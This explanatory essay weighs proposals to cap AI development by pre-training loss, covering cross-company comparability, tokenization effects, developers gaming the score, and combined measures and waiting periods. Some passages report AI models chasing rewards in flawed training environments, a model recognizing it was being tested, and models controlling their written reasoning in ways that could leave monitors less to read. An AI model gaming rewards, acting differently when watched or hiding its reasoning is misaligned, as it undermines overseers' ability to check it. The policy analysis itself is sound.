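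| Model | Loss | Capability score | Cap at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Passes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Passes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Passes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

If the real concern were models that score above 140, stopping GPT-4.5 would be a false alarm, and passing o1 and o3 would be misses. Moving the cap cannot fix this, because GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so any cap that stops o3 also stops GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models show a similar mismatch between loss and score, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring about ten points apart despite nearly identical losses.

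Pachocki could reasonably answer that GPT-4.5 was worth stopping because somebody could have given it the training that made o3 strong. He sees pre-training as the source of a model's abilities and the later stages as ways to draw them out. Loss is also a better measure of capability when the differences are large, and nobody doubts that a model with a loss of 0.76 is more capable than one with a loss of 0.99.

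But the exception lasted a long time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all its progress in that period came after pre-training. In 2026 loss began falling much faster, but two public capability indexes showed no matching break. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this hypothesis is right, a given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

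Kaplan writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is probably capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too. Staying on the permitted side of a loss limit is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, although crossing the limit is decent evidence that it is capable.

### Why developers' scores cannot be compared

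Claude 1, released in March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If models had been banned once their loss fell to 0.70 on their own company's scale, Claude 1 would have been banned, while OpenAI's best models three years later would still have been allowed. The two companies test on different text and use different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

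Even on the same text, the way a developer divides it into tokens changes the average. Suppose that two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200:

$$\frac{200}{250} = 0.80, \qquad \frac{200}{200} = 1.00.$$

A cap at 0.89 would block the first model and allow the second. This is easy to fix. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests dividing the total by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokens. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its own model on OpenAI's text. The model uses the same tokens as OpenAI, so its score of 0.819 is directly comparable.

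Differences in training data are harder to remove. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being better overall. Du (2024) found that models with the same loss performed equally well on various tasks, but only when they had the same training data, tokens and basic design. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that training data determines how losses on different texts and tasks relate, while model size matters much less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ordinary test questions instead of loss to compare models trained on different data, although this made the results noisier.

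An independent body could hold a secret and varied set of texts and score every developer's models on it. That would settle the units and make it harder to train for the test. The body would still have to choose how much of the set should be code, and each developer would have reasons to prefer a different proportion.

### Gaming the score and shifting the risk

Under a cap, a developer wants its loss to look worse. Kaplan's examples of ways to do this, as 机器之心 reports them, include changing how the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) falls at the end of pre-training, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product. With a cap at 0.89, raising the loss from 0.885 to 0.895 would be enough to stay within it.

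This kind of gaming would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a capability score look worse is more expensive, since the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about it. Auditors inside the company could catch a lie, but they would have more trouble with an odd learning rate, because an engineer can usually give an innocent reason for it.

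A developer could also obey the cap and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards, and a mistake in one can teach a model to chase the reward rather than complete the task. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

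He also gives misbehavior scores from automated tests, where lower is better. Four recent Claude models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, in order from the smallest pre-trained model to the largest. This is weak evidence that stronger pre-training makes models safer, because there are only four models, all from one company, and the best-scoring one was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

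OpenAI, by contrast, worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves overseers less to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. He replies that the models that do the monitoring will improve too. The two companies mainly need to find out whether those models will improve fast enough, and they won't learn that from a better loss measure.

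Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Kaplan's points, that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they might then jump well past the old one in a single run.

### What Kaplan proposes

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Both companies have already committed to admitting them.

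These measures would have caught o3, but people dispute them too. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's capability index relies on hundreds of mostly internal tests, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's public ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on such indexes greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. The doubts about METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic show that careful people can also disagree widely about the last measure.

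The framework would work alongside a waiting period suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A waiting period is easier to measure than a model's capabilities, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see when the 14 days start or whether the company keeps to them.

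### Adopt, combine or publish first

The case for adopting a flawed limit now is that a better one may come too late. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show OpenAI's loss falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in

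$$\frac{0.732-0.70}{0.156} \approx 0.2 \text{ years},$$

or about two and a half months. At the old rate it would take almost a year and a half. The trend could easily change, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Still, developers who spend a year negotiating over units may find that their models have passed the point where they meant to stop.

The main weakness of such a limit is that developers may soon ask to suspend it. The first developer to reach it could quote Pachocki's list of flaws, and nobody could accuse the developer of inventing them after seeing the result. As with the compute thresholds, no particular event would end the suspension. A revision date helps only if people keep to it, and the EU has still not updated its compute threshold.

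The developers could protect the limit by listing the known flaws in the agreement and stating that they are not grounds for a suspension. Only a new error would justify one, such as a fault in the test text that nobody could have found in time. The US Clean Air Act puts a similar condition on the EPA's power to suspend a rule. The agreement should also keep the old limit in force if the revision date passes without a new limit, so that a party that dislikes the old one gains nothing by stalling.

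Using several measures together would deal with the problem of o3. In the earlier example, suppose that a model must stop if its loss is below 0.89 or its capability score is above 140. That rule catches o1 and o3 as well as GPT-4.5. If a model had to stop only when it met both conditions, none of the four would stop, so "or" is better for anyone mainly worried about misses. An "or" rule also suits a measure that gives only a lower bound, because the capability score can catch models that the loss limit misses.

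More measures also mean more errors and more arguments. If each of three measures has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping a harmless model, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27 \text{ percent}.$$

The developers would have to agree on three definitions and three thresholds instead of one of each, which could take longer than the technical work. A developer that crossed only one threshold would then ask for relief because it had not crossed the other two.

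Publishing figures first is the easiest course, and companies have already started. Microsoft and Anthropic both released theirs within two weeks of OpenAI. Mowshowitz argues that the numbers don't need to be comparable across companies at first, because people most need to see how they change across each company's own models. Before a limit exists, a developer gains nothing by making its loss look worse, so these early scores also give later auditors a baseline for spotting a suspicious change.

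But publication doesn't restrain developers, who can release a chart each month and train as fast as before. A demand for one more year of data can also become the kind of delay that the tobacco companies wanted. Publication is voluntary too, and companies that see where a limit is likely to fall may stop publishing or argue for a limit just beyond their next model.

The choice gets easier if the first limit requires something milder than stopping a training run. Developers could publish their scores now and agree that crossing either a loss line or a capability line triggers a review by outside evaluators and a short waiting period. A false alarm would then cause only some weeks of delay, and the evaluators' reports would help the developers decide whether to add a duty to stop altogether. The agreement should set a date for that decision, and the lighter duties should continue if the developers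 haven't decided by then.
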